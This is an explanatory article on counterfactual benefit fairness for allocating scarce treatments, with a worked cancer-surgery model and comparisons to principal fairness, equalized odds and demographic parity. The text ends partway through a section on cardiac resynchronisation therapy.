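# Counterfactual benefit fairness: removing the direct effect of a protected attribute from estimated treatment benefit

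## Treatment benefit and the ways a protected attribute can influence it

Counterfactual benefit fairness is a rule for allocating a scarce treatment. Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim proposed it in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) for decision-makers who rank people by how much a model predicts they will gain. They were concerned that the predicted gain may depend on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not count against a person in a decision. A hospital that follows the rule re-estimates each patient's gain as if the attribute had another value along the causal pathways the hospital considers unfair, then allocates the treatment by the adjusted estimates.

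In 2018 the United Kingdom introduced a National Liver Offering Scheme which, for most patients, offers livers from deceased donors according to calculated transplant benefit, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The calculation combines a statistical model of survival on the waiting list with one of survival after a transplant. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and then to patients within each centre by estimated need. Ranking patients by need can give a different order from ranking them by benefit, because someone close to death may still gain little from a transplant.

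Suppose a hospital can operate on only half of the patients who might want surgery. It ranks them by how much it estimates each would benefit, and finds that women rank lower than men. This could happen for different reasons. Surgery may help women less than men with the same disease. Doctors may have caught the women's disease earlier, so the women are less ill and have less to gain. Or the women at this hospital may happen to be older, and age may reduce the benefit for anyone. The ranking would look the same in each case, so the hospital has to know the reason to judge whether the ranking is unfair.

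Liver allocation in the United States disadvantages women through a known mechanism. The American score, MELD, ranks patients by urgency rather than by how much they would gain from a transplant, so this problem is related to fairness in treatment benefit but distinct from it. The score depends partly on creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess kidney function. Women typically have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so they tend to score one or two points below men with equally poor kidney function, according to *new scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants* (Stanford Medicine, 2022). One study found that women on the waiting list were 14.4% less likely than men to receive a liver and 8.6% more likely to die waiting.

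### Potential outcomes and benefit

A patient's gain from treatment is the difference between two potential outcomes. Let Y be the outcome a hospital cares about, such as whether a patient is alive after two years (1 if alive, 0 if not). Y₁ is the outcome if the hospital treats the patient, and Y₀ is the outcome if it does not. The individual gain, Y₁ − Y₀, is 1 for a patient whom treatment saves, 0 for a patient whose survival it does not affect, and −1 for a patient whom it kills. Nobody can observe this gain, because only one of the two outcomes occurs for each patient.

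What a hospital can estimate is an average over patients who look alike on paper:

Δ(x, z, w) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x, z, w]

E means the average, and the bar restricts it to patients with the recorded characteristics x, z and w. The value of the protected attribute is x, z covers background characteristics such as age, and w covers characteristics the attribute may have affected, such as how ill the patient is. Statisticians call Δ the conditional average treatment effect, and Plecko and Bareinboim call it the benefit.

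When the outcome is survival, benefit is the survival rate with treatment minus the rate without it. If 58 out of 100 patients of a certain kind would survive with surgery and 38 would survive without it, the benefit for patients of that kind is 0.20. This is also the share of patients whom surgery saves minus the share whom it kills, so surgery might save 20 of the 100 and kill none, or save 30 and kill 10. A hospital that ranks patients by benefit is therefore ranking types of patient by how much surgery raises their survival rate, without knowing which individuals it would save.

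The hospital can estimate the benefit from its own records if, among patients who match on the record, nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of treatment and survival. It takes the survival rate of treated patients with characteristics x, z and w and subtracts the survival rate of untreated patients with the same characteristics. If surgeons avoid frail patients and nobody records frailty, part of this difference comes from the treated patients being more robust, not from surgery. When the condition holds, the benefit is identifiable, which means that an analyst with unlimited data of the available kind could compute it exactly.

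The hospital must then choose a treatment rule that makes the average outcome as good as possible while treating no more than a fixed share of patients, called the budget. If everyone with a positive benefit fits within the budget, the hospital treats them all. Otherwise, it must rank them by benefit. The definition of benefit also applies outside medicine. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) uses it for decisions that improve people's qualifications, with benefit measured as the gain in qualification instead of survival.

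### Structural causal models

A hospital can use survival rates to decide whom to treat first, but they don't show how sex influences treatment benefit. To study that influence, Plecko and Bareinboim use structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model has one equation for each recorded variable. The equation determines the variable's value from some of the other variables and from unrecorded background factors that differ from person to person. Given a person's background factors, the equations determine all of that person's recorded variables.

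The analyst can also use the equations to find what a person's outcome would have been if some variable had taken a different value. The analyst replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value, keeps every other equation and all the background factors the same, and solves the equations again. The resulting outcome is called a potential outcome. The procedure is the same whether the variable is a treatment or sex.

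Plecko and Bareinboim's earlier *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) illustrates this with a well-known set of data on admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points above the rate for women. In a simplified model of the case, applicants choose between the sciences and the arts and humanities. A woman applies to a science department with probability 0.5 and a man with probability 0.5 + λ. The probability of admission is 0.1, plus α for a man, plus β for anyone who applies to a science department. Working through the equations gives a gap between men and women of

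α + λβ

The term α is the direct effect of gender on the admissions decision, and λβ is the indirect effect through the choice of department. The Berkeley data are compatible with α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, which gives a gap of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 with no preference for men in the decision itself. The size of the gap does not identify its cause, because α = 0.14 and β = 0 would produce the same 14 points, and the university would then be favouring men directly.

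### The standard fairness model and its three routes

Few hospitals could write down the true equation for every variable in their records, but a causal diagram doesn't require these equations. It has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first might appear in the second's equation, whatever form that equation takes. The diagram's assumptions are its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence.

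The standard fairness model is a ready-made diagram that requires even less of the analyst, who only has to sort the variables into groups. The version for treatment decisions has five groups.

| Symbol | Group | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Protected attribute | The characteristic that should not count against a person | Sex |
| Z | Confounders | Variables that go together with the attribute but that it does not cause | Age |
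| W | Mediators | Variables that the attribute may affect and that in turn affect the outcome | Severity of illness at diagnosis |
| D | Treatment decision | Whether the person receives the treatment | Surgery or none |
| Y | Outcome | What the decision-maker wants to improve | Survival after two years |

The attribute and the confounders each have arrows to the mediators, the decision and the outcome. The mediators have arrows to the decision and the outcome, and the decision has an arrow to the outcome. A dashed double-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders allows them to be associated through some shared background. No other pair of groups has such an arrow, which represents the assumption that no hidden common cause connects them.

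The analyst does not need to know how the variables within a group affect one another. For example, *Causal Fairness Analysis* uses records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used an algorithm to predict reoffending. It treats race as the protected attribute, age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge as mediators. How the three mediators affect one another can remain unknown. *PopResume* (2026), an evaluation of AI models that screen job applicants, uses the version of this template that has no separate treatment decision.

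Sex and benefit can be connected along three routes in this diagram. On the direct route, sex changes what the treatment does for patients of the same age and severity, perhaps because men's and women's bodies respond differently to the operation. "Direct" here means only that the influence bypasses the measured mediators. If body size were the real reason and nobody had recorded it, the influence would still count as direct. On the indirect route, sex influences benefit through a mediator. Sex affects how severe the disease is when doctors find it, and severity affects how much surgery can help. On the spurious route, sex and benefit are associated without sex affecting benefit. If the men in the records are older than the women and older patients benefit more, men will show a higher average benefit, even though changing a patient's sex would not change that patient's prospects.

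A protected attribute can influence the outcome without influencing the benefit of treatment. If women's survival rate is ten percentage points higher than men's both with and without surgery, sex affects survival, but the benefit, which is the difference surgery makes to survival, is the same for both sexes. The routes by which an attribute influences the outcome matter for allocation only to the extent that they change the benefit.

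Researchers had distinguished acceptable from unacceptable effects of a protected attribute on predictions and decisions before anyone applied the distinction to benefit. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, considered a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. This standard forbids every causal effect of the attribute on the prediction. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, defined discrimination more narrowly as effects along disallowed pathways, which depend on the situation. For example, a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applied this idea to individual decisions, treating a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the attribute differed along the unfair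 pathways only. Chiappa and Gillam did not consider the pathway through choice of department at Berkeley unfair. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) extended the work to rules for action, such as which calls to a child-abuse hotline should lead to a visit. Plecko and Bareinboim instead examined the benefit by which a decision-maker ranks people, and asked whether the attribute influences it in a way the decision-maker would call discriminatory.

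### The cancer-surgery model

Plecko and Bareinboim develop their definitions using an invented hospital example that can be solved by hand. A clinical team treats cancer patients, half men and half women. The team knows each patient's sex and the severity of the illness, W, which is measured from 0 to 1 by a biopsy. It wants as many patients as possible to be alive after two years, but it can operate on only half of the patients. The model has no confounders.

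Each patient has an unrecorded background factor U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that determines severity together with sex:

- for a man, W = √U
- for a woman, W = 1 − √(1 − U)

A patient with U = 0.64 has a severity of 0.8 as a man and 0.4 as a woman. The severity is lower as a woman because, in the story, women attend regular screening and doctors find their cancers earlier.

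The two equations determine the distribution of severity in each group. A man's severity is below w exactly when U is below w², so a share w² of men fall below w, and the density of severity among men (the height of an idealised histogram) is 2w. This density rises linearly from zero for the mildest cases to its maximum for the most severe. Among women, the share below w is 1 − (1 − w)², so the density is 2(1 − w), the mirror image of the density for men. Average severity is two thirds for men and one third for women.

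Survival depends on severity, on surgery, and on a second background factor V, which stands for the patient's resilience and is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With D = 1 for surgery and D = 0 for none, a patient is alive after two years if

V + (1/3)WD − (1/5)W > 0.5

Without surgery, a patient of severity w needs a resilience above 0.5 + w/5 and so survives with probability 0.5 − w/5. Surgery adds w/3 to the left-hand side of the condition, which raises the probability of survival to 0.5 + 2w/15. The difference between the two probabilities is the benefit:

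Δ = w/3

| Severity | Survival without surgery | Survival with surgery | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 54% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 38% | 58% | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 62% | 0.30 |

The formula for benefit does not include sex, so a man and a woman with equally severe cancers gain equally from surgery. Because the model has no confounders, sex is related to benefit only through severity. Ranking these patients by benefit therefore means ranking them by severity. Because doctors catch women's cancers earlier, women tend to rank lower on the list from which the team will choose half the patients.

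## Equal chances of treatment at equal benefit

A hospital that knows each patient's benefit can still treat men and women differently. It might settle every tie in the men's favour, for example, or pass over women near the top of the list. Plecko and Bareinboim begin with a requirement that rules this out. Benefit fairness holds when people with equal benefit have equal chances of treatment, whatever their group:

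P(treated | Δ = δ, men) = P(treated | Δ = δ, women), for every value of δ

This equation compares people who may have little in common except their benefit. A 70-year-old man with a moderate cancer and a 50-year-old woman with a severe one both have δ = 0.20 if surgery raises the survival rate of patients like them by 20 percentage points.

The equation compares group averages. A hospital could satisfy it while treating all the older men at δ = 0.20 and none of the younger ones, as long as the share of men treated at that level matched the share of women. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* sets a stricter requirement, that any man and any woman with equal benefit must have the same chance of treatment. To measure how far a policy departs from this, it takes the difference between the chances of treatment for each pair of a man and a woman and multiplies it by ε / (ε + the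 difference between their benefits), where ε is a small number that the analyst chooses. Pairs with nearly equal benefit therefore count most. This weighting is useful because two patients rarely have exactly the same estimated benefit.

### The algorithm

Plecko and Bareinboim give a procedure that satisfies benefit fairness within a fixed budget:

1. Estimate the benefit for every combination of recorded characteristics.
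2. If everyone with a positive benefit fits within the budget, treat them all and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the cut-off. This is the level of benefit at which the patients above it fit within the budget, but adding the patients exactly at it would exceed the budget.
4. Treat everyone above the cut-off.
5. Hold a lottery for the remaining places among the patients exactly at the cut-off, with the same chance of winning for men and women. That chance is the unspent budget divided by the share of patients at the cut-off.

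Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and can perform 500 operations. The benefit of surgery is above the cut-off for 450 patients and exactly at it for another 100, made up of 60 men and 40 women. A lottery for the remaining 50 operations gives each of these 100 patients a chance of one half, so on average 30 men and 20 women get surgery. If the hospital gave all 50 operations to men instead, the same number of patients would survive on average, because everyone at the cut-off has the same benefit. But men at the cut-off would have a five-in-six chance of surgery, and women at the cut-off would have none.

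Apart from the lottery, this is the usual way to allocate treatments by benefit. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, describe treating people in decreasing order of estimated benefit until the budget runs out as the de facto gold standard. They also show that, for natural distributions of benefit, coarse estimates are enough for nearly the best possible total gain.

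In the cancer model, severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across all patients, because the densities for men (2w) and women (2 − 2w) average to 1. Half of the patients therefore have a severity above 1/2. The team can operate on half, so the algorithm selects everyone whose severity exceeds 1/2, which corresponds to a benefit above 1/6. The team needs no lottery because severity varies continuously, so the share of patients exactly at the cut-off is zero.

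### Why no other policy gives a better average outcome

Take patients of one type, with survival rate m₁ with treatment and m₀ without it. If the hospital treats them with probability p, their survival rate is

p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ = m₀ + p·Δ

This step is valid because the policy uses only the recorded characteristics. Among patients with the same record, chance alone decides who gets treatment, so the treated and the untreated don't differ systematically. Averaging over all types gives

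average survival = average survival without treatment + average of (p·Δ)

The hospital can influence only the second term, and each treatment uses the same amount of the budget, whatever its benefit. Suppose a policy treats someone with a benefit of 0.10 and leaves out someone with a benefit of 0.20. Swapping the two raises the expected number of survivors by 0.10 without using more of the budget. No such swap can improve the algorithm's policy, because everyone it treats has at least as much benefit as everyone it leaves out. Patients at the cut-off have equal benefit, so the hospital can hold the lottery fairly without reducing the expected number of survivors.

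In the cancer model, 40% of patients would survive if the team operated on nobody. Operating on a random half would raise this to 48.3%, and operating on everyone with severity above 1/2 would raise it to 52.5%. No other way of choosing half the patients by sex and severity does better.

A decision-maker can satisfy benefit fairness without sacrificing any of its objective only when that objective is the same outcome that defines benefit. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* tests benefit fairness in a simulation where a bank maximises profit and benefit is how much a loan improves the borrower's credit qualification. Adding benefit fairness tended to reduce the bank's profit.

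### Principal fairness

Suppose the surgical team could see each patient's resilience as well as the severity of the cancer. It would know exactly whom surgery would save. These patients make up one sixth of the total, so the team could operate on all of them and leave much of its budget unspent. With such knowledge, it could sort patients into four types:

- helped: the patient survives only with surgery
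- harmed: the patient survives only without surgery
- safe: the patient survives either way
- doomed: the patient dies either way

Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use these types to define a different criterion, principal fairness, which requires that the decision not depend on the protected attribute among people of the same type. Their main example is a judge who decides whether to detain people before trial, where the outcome is whether they commit a new crime. If two people would behave the same as each other when released, and the same as each other when detained, the judge should not treat them differently because of their race.

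Imai and Jiang argue that a fairness criterion for decisions must consider how those decisions affect people. Many statistical criteria compare people by their observed outcomes, which the decision itself may have changed. Principal fairness compares people of the same type, which the decision cannot change because it is fixed beforehand. It also avoids asking what would have happened if someone had belonged to another race, which some statisticians consider ill-defined because nobody can intervene to change a person's race. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, give a reason to focus on the people treatment would help. If a programme reaches a smaller share of them in one group, it is meeting that group's needs less well.

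The surgical team's rule is unequal by this standard. Surgery harms nobody in the model, because it never makes the survival condition harder to meet. The share of patients helped at severity w therefore equals the benefit, w/3, for both men and women.

For men, multiplying the density of severity by the share helped gives 2w × w/3 = 2w²/3. The area under this curve from 0 to 1 is 2/9, which is the share of all men whom surgery would save. The area from 1/2 to 1 is 2/9 × (1 − 1/8) = 7/36, which is the share whom surgery would save and who get it. The rule therefore reaches

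(7/36) ÷ (2/9) = 7/8 of the men who would be helped

For women, the same multiplication gives 2(1 − w) × w/3. The area from 0 to 1 is 1/9. The curve is symmetrical around w = 1/2, so half of its area lies above the cut-off, and the rule reaches

(1/18) ÷ (1/9) = 1/2 of the women who would be helped

Out of 1,000 men, surgery would save 222, and 194 of them would receive it under the rule. Out of 1,000 women, surgery would save 111, and 56 of them would receive it.

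This happens even though the rule makes the same decision for any man and woman of equal severity. The women whom surgery would save tend to have milder cancers than the men it would save, so more of them fall below the cut-off. To operate on equal shares of these women and men with the same budget, the team would need severity cut-offs of about 0.35 for women and 0.65 for men. It would then turn away a man of severity 0.6, whose benefit is 0.20, and operate on a woman of severity 0.4, whose benefit is 0.13.

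Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that principal fairness suits an all-knowing decision-maker. Real doctors cannot see resilience, so they have to use severity to predict who will benefit. This is a stronger defense of the doctors than of the hospital because, as Kallus and Zhou point out, the institution usually chooses which characteristics to record. They note that such gaps can arise because those characteristics predict response to treatment better in one group than in another. In the cancer model, a test that measured resilience would let the team treat every man and woman whom treatment would help.

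### Why nobody can identify the helped

Principal fairness has a further difficulty, which is that a hospital generally cannot check whether its policy satisfies it. At severity 0.6, the 58% who survive with surgery are the helped and the safe, and the 38% who survive without it are the harmed and the safe. Many combinations of the four types fit these two rates:

| | Helped | Harmed | Safe | Doomed |
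|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest helped | 20% | 0% | 38% | 42% |
| Most helped | 58% | 38% | 0% | 4% |

Harmed patients would survive without surgery and die with it, so their share cannot exceed either the survival rate without surgery or the death rate with it. The smaller of these is 38%, so the share helped lies between 20% and 58%. More records would not narrow this range, and neither would a randomised trial, which provides the same two survival rates and still shows only one outcome for each patient. Côté and Wang (2026), in *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments*, describe this as a general limit on what experiments reveal about the distribution of treatment effects.

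Kallus and Zhou give a formula for the share of the people a treatment helps that a policy reaches, given any assumption about how many people the treatment harms. In the cancer model, when the assumed share harmed can take any value the survival rates allow at each severity and for each sex, the formula gives between 59% and 94% for men and between 12% and 73% for women. Because these ranges overlap, the team could not tell from the survival rates alone whether its rule reaches a larger share of the men the treatment helps or of the women it helps.

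One assumption closes the range. Monotonicity means that treatment leaves nobody worse off. The share harmed is then zero, and the share helped equals the benefit. The share of the helped that a policy reaches in a group becomes

(average benefit of those treated × share treated) ÷ average benefit in the whole group

For men in the cancer model this is (7/27 × 3/4) ÷ 2/9 = 7/8, as before. Kallus and Zhou consider monotonicity defensible for interventions such as job training, though data cannot confirm it. Plecko and Bareinboim doubt that it holds for surgery, which can kill patients who would otherwise have lived.

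Imai and Jiang assume monotonicity for most of their results, but they also show how to examine what happens if it fails, by supposing a ratio of harmed to helped people and recalculating. If this ratio is the same at every severity in the cancer model, the figures of 7/8 and 1/2 do not change, because the number of helped patients rises by the same factor above and below the cut-off. They would change if surgery harmed more patients for each one it helped among mild cases than among severe ones, or the reverse.

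*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) applies principal fairness to real recommendations about which school track students should enter. It warns that a difference by immigrant status may need careful interpretation, because immigrant status may stand in for socio-economic status. Benefit fairness requires less information from the data than principal fairness, because a hospital needs to know only the benefit, which depends on the difference between the two survival rates and not on the mix of types that produces it.

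### Equal treatment by need

Another criterion, counterfactual equalized odds, uses only the outcome without treatment. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for risk scores. Here, it would require the surgical team to treat men and women at equal rates among patients who would die without surgery, and also among patients who would survive without it. A hospital can estimate these rates under much the same condition as benefit, because each rate involves only one potential outcome.

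Coston and colleagues give an example about tutoring to explain why they do not use observed outcomes. Suppose every student who gets a tutor passes an exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to produce more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it correctly flagged got tutors and passed.

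Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, developed a method for adjusting an existing risk score to approximately meet the criterion. They defend the focus on need with the example of child-welfare hotlines, where staff must open an investigation whenever a child appears to be in danger, regardless of how likely the investigation is to succeed. This argument is weaker for a scarce operation, because many patients who would die without surgery would also die with it, and operating on them takes slots from patients whom surgery could save.

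Imai and Jiang make a similar criticism, using invented figures for a judge who satisfies principal fairness. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66% in one group and 62% in the other, which violates counterfactual equalized odds. The judge treats people of each type alike in both groups, but the first group contains a larger proportion of people who would commit a crime even in detention, and the judge detains such people more often.

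Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that imposing either principal fairness or a version of counterfactual equalized odds based on the outcome with treatment almost always produces a policy that every stakeholder in a broad class would consider worse than some available alternative. In college admissions, for example, the constrained policy would lead to fewer degrees and a less diverse student body than the college could have achieved. The algorithm for benefit fairness cannot fail in this way, because no policy within the budget has a better average outcome than the one it produces.

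### Equal shares and equal gains

Demographic parity is simpler than any of these. It requires the hospital to treat the same share of men as of women. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) uses it to design treatment policies, under the name "action fairness", and *FairITR* (2026) applies it to choices among several treatments. According to the 2025 paper, parity is particularly relevant when a treatment helps every group, even if it helps some more than others. The paper also describes a harder case, in which an employment agency assigns people to vocational training or language courses. Even if citizens gain more from the training and foreigners gain more from the courses, parity requires the agency to send the same share of citizens as of foreigners to each programme.

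Plecko and Bareinboim prove that benefit fairness guarantees demographic parity when benefit has the same distribution in both groups. Men and women with the same benefit have the same chance of treatment, so if equal shares of men and women are at each level of benefit, equal shares are treated overall. When the distributions differ, benefit fairness does not guarantee parity, though parity could still hold at a particular budget if equal shares of men and women happened to lie above the cut-off.

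A hospital could also compare what each group gains from a change of policy. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023) propose an "equal benefit" constraint, which differs from benefit fairness despite its name. It requires the improvement in outcomes over the old policy to have the same distribution in every group. They recommend it for decision-makers who want to preserve differences they consider legitimate, such as tax advantages for working mothers, or avoid adding to existing differences. For example, an update to a health app might suit younger users better, and the developer may not want to widen the health gap between age groups.

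A person's improvement is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which occurs, so this constraint has the same difficulty as principal fairness. Gultchin and colleagues assume that the outcomes under the old and new policies follow a joint normal distribution with an unknown correlation. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the distribution of improvements in each group, then choose a policy that makes these bounds approximately match across groups.

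Benefit fairness, which treats people with equal benefit alike, can conflict with equal gains. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* shows that benefit fairness makes the average immediate gains from treatment equal if the people considered for treatment have the same distribution of benefit in both groups. If the distributions differ, it can preserve or even create a gap in those gains.

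### The gap that remains

The surgical team's rule satisfies benefit fairness exactly, since men and women of equal severity have equal benefit and the team makes the same decision for both. Its results are far from equal in every other respect:

| Quantity | Criterion that calls for equality | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share treated, among patients whom surgery would save | Principal fairness | 87.5% | 50% |
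| Share treated, among patients who would die without surgery | Counterfactual equalized odds | 78% | 28% |
| Average rise in survival, compared with no surgery | Equal benefit | 19 points | 6 points |
| Share treated, among all patients | Demographic parity | 75% | 25% |

The last row follows from the distributions of severity, which put a quarter of men and three quarters of women below the cut-off of 1/2, and the rest get surgery.

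Benefit fairness does not limit this 50-point gap, because it compares only patients with equal benefit. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore regard it as a minimal requirement, which a hospital may need to strengthen if the hospital considers the cause of the difference in benefit unfair. In this model, the difference arises because doctors find women's cancers earlier.

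## What a direct effect on benefit is, and when it is unfair

In the cancer model, the average benefit of surgery is 2/9 for men and 1/9 for women. Before the hospital can judge whether this gap is unfair, it needs to know how much of the gap comes from each route in the standard fairness model. Plecko and Bareinboim divide the gap by comparing four averages:

- M: the average benefit of the men as they are
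- A: the average benefit the same men would have if they were women along the direct route only, so that each keeps his present severity
- B: the average benefit the same men would have if they were women along both causal routes, so that their severity changes too
- F: the average benefit of the women as they are

Going from M to A changes only what surgery does for patients of a given severity. Going from A to B changes only the mediators. Going from B to F replaces the men with actual women, who may differ from them in age and other confounders. This gives

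direct effect = A − M

indirect effect = A − B

spurious effect = B − F

and the gap between the groups is

F − M = direct − indirect − spurious

The minus signs appear because Plecko and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, from women to men. An indirect effect of 1/9 therefore means this route lowers women's average benefit by 1/9.

A and B describe hypothetical worlds, but under the assumptions of the standard fairness model a hospital can compute them from its records. Let Δ(woman, z, w) be the benefit for women with background characteristics z and mediators w, and let P(w | men, z) be the share of men with background z whose mediators are w. Summing over every combination of z and w,

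direct = Σ [Δ(woman, z, w) − Δ(man, z, w)] × P(w | men, z) × P(z | men)

indirect = Σ Δ(woman, z, w) × [P(w | men, z) − P(w | women, z)] × P(z | men)

spurious = Σ Δ(woman, z, w) × P(w | women, z) × [P(z | men) − P(z | women)]

The direct effect is the difference in benefit between women and men with matching records, averaged over men's records. The spurious term in Plecko and Bareinboim's appendix is worth checking before using the formulas. Its definition swaps two group labels, and the formula for computing it reverses the subtraction, so the three parts do not add up to the gap with the signs as printed.

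In the cancer model, surgery raises survival by w/3 for either sex, so scoring a man as a woman of the same severity does not change his benefit, and A = M = 2/9. If the same men had been women along both the direct and indirect routes, their average severity would have been 1/3 instead of 2/3, so B = 1/9. There are no confounders, so F = B. The direct, indirect and spurious routes contribute 0, −1/9 and 0 to the gap. The 50-point gap in treatment also comes entirely through severity.

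Suppose instead that surgery raised women's survival by only w/4. The gap in average benefit would grow to 13.9 percentage points. The direct effect would account for 5.6 points of that gap if it were averaged over the men's records, leaving 8.3 for the indirect effect, but only 2.8 points if it were averaged over the women's, leaving 11.1. The two divisions differ because the direct effect is larger among severely ill patients, and more of the men are severely ill. Both are correct, so an analyst who reports a direct effect should also report which group's records it averages over.

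### Effects on the decision, on the outcome and on benefit

Sex can have a direct effect on the treatment decision, the outcome, or the benefit of treatment. It has a direct effect on the decision if doctors operate on men more often than on women of the same age and severity. It has a direct effect on the outcome if women survive more often than men of the same age and severity who received the same treatment. It has a direct effect on benefit only if it changes how much the treatment helps patients with the same background and measured mediators.

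For patients with a given record, let m₁ be the survival rate with surgery and m₀ the rate without it. The direct effect on benefit at that record is

[m₁(woman) − m₀(woman)] − [m₁(man) − m₀(man)]

which is the same as

[m₁(woman) − m₁(man)] − [m₀(woman) − m₀(man)]

The second version is the direct effect of sex on survival with surgery minus its direct effect on survival without surgery. The two effects cancel if sex directly changes both survival rates by the same amount. Statisticians call any remaining difference an interaction between sex and treatment.

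The algorithm for benefit fairness lets sex influence the decision only through the estimated benefit. In the intensive-care data that Plecko and Bareinboim analysed, men appeared to gain more from ventilation than women with matching records, so sex could still influence decisions made with the algorithm.

### Differences that depend on the scale

Suppose a treatment halves the risk of death for everyone, but men with a given record face twice the risk that women with the same record do:

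| | Risk of death, untreated | Risk of death, treated | Relative reduction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 points |
| Women | 10% | 5% | 50% | 5 points |

A doctor might reasonably say that this treatment works equally well in both sexes, but by Plecko and Bareinboim's definition, being a woman has a direct effect on benefit of −5 points. If a treatment instead lowered both risks by 10 points, sex would have no direct effect on benefit, although the treatment would halve men's risk and eliminate women's. When the untreated risks differ and the treatment has any effect, its absolute and relative effects cannot both be the same for men and women.

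Absolute benefit is the right scale for counting lives saved. Treating 100 of these men saves ten lives, and treating 100 of the women saves five. The five-point difference is not necessarily an injustice to women. The men benefit more because their risk of dying without treatment is higher, and a hospital that scored everyone as a woman would ignore that extra risk.

### Opposite effects that cancel

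A direct effect of zero on average can conceal large effects at particular levels of severity. Suppose half of the men have mild cancers and half have severe ones:

| Severity | Benefit for men | Benefit for women | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The direct effect averages zero over the men, but if the budget sets the cut-off at 0.22, the hospital operates on every man with a severe cancer and on no women. The average over the women's records might not be zero. It would be +0.025 if three quarters of the women had mild cancers.

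For this reason, counterfactual benefit fairness requires more than a zero average. Plecko and Bareinboim require that changing the attribute along the unfair pathway leave the benefit unchanged for every combination of recorded characteristics. A hospital should therefore check the direct effect for each combination before concluding that there is nothing to remove. This check can still miss effects, because benefit is itself an average. Being a woman could raise the gain from surgery for some patients with a given record and lower it for others, and if these effects cancelled out, the hospital's data would show no difference.

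### An argument for removing the direct effect

A direct effect on benefit is a statistical quantity, and nothing in its formula makes it unfair. Plecko and Bareinboim leave that judgement to the decision-maker. A hospital that wants to justify removing the effect needs something like the following argument:

1. The protected attribute causes the difference in benefit.
2. The way it does so is unjust, or the law does not allow the attribute to count.
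3. A hospital should not pass on such a difference when it allocates treatment.
4. Therefore, the hospital should allocate treatment as if the difference did not exist.

The legal version of the second premise has some support. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim connect direct effects with the doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using a protected attribute in a decision. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, quote a 1996 ruling on employment discrimination by an American appeals court. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. A hospital that ranks patients by unadjusted benefit would fail a test like this whenever a direct effect moved a patient across the cut-off. But the ruling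 concerned employers, and medical guidelines sometimes openly recommend different treatment for men and women.

Zhang and colleagues define a fair decision as the one a person deserves because of their actions, efforts or abilities. This definition supports removing the direct effect less strongly in medicine than it might in hiring, because nobody earns a body that responds well to surgery, whether the reason is sex, age or a rare gene. If a difference in benefit were unfair merely because nobody had earned it, the hospital would have to stop ranking patients by benefit.

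The second premise is open to dispute even in Plecko and Bareinboim's example. Their clinicians decide that the indirect effect of sex is unfair, but women in this model have fewer operations partly because screening caught their cancers early, which leaves them less to gain from surgery. Whether the premises hold for a direct effect depends on its cause, which could be biology, worse care for one group, or an error in the records.

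### When the cause is biological

Cardiac resynchronisation therapy has a well-documented sex difference. In some people with heart failure, the electrical signal for each heartbeat spreads too slowly, so parts of the heart contract out of step. The therapy uses an implanted device to restore the timing. Doctors select patients partly by QRS duration, the time in milliseconds the signal takes to cross the heart's lower chambers.

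Across seven major randomised trials, the device reduced death or hospital admission for heart failure by 46% in women and 23% in men, according to *Resynchronising care* (van Pelt, Erzeel and colleagues, 2026). These are relative reductions, so if women's untreated risk were half that of men, the absolute benefits would be roughly equal. In women with a QRS duration of 130 to 149 milliseconds, adding resynchronisation to a defibrillator lowered the absolute rate of heart failure or death by 23 percentage points in three pooled trials, according to *Sex and gender differences in myocarditis and dilated cardiomyopathy*. Men in the same QRS range had no reduction in risk in one of the large trials that van Pelt and colleagues review.

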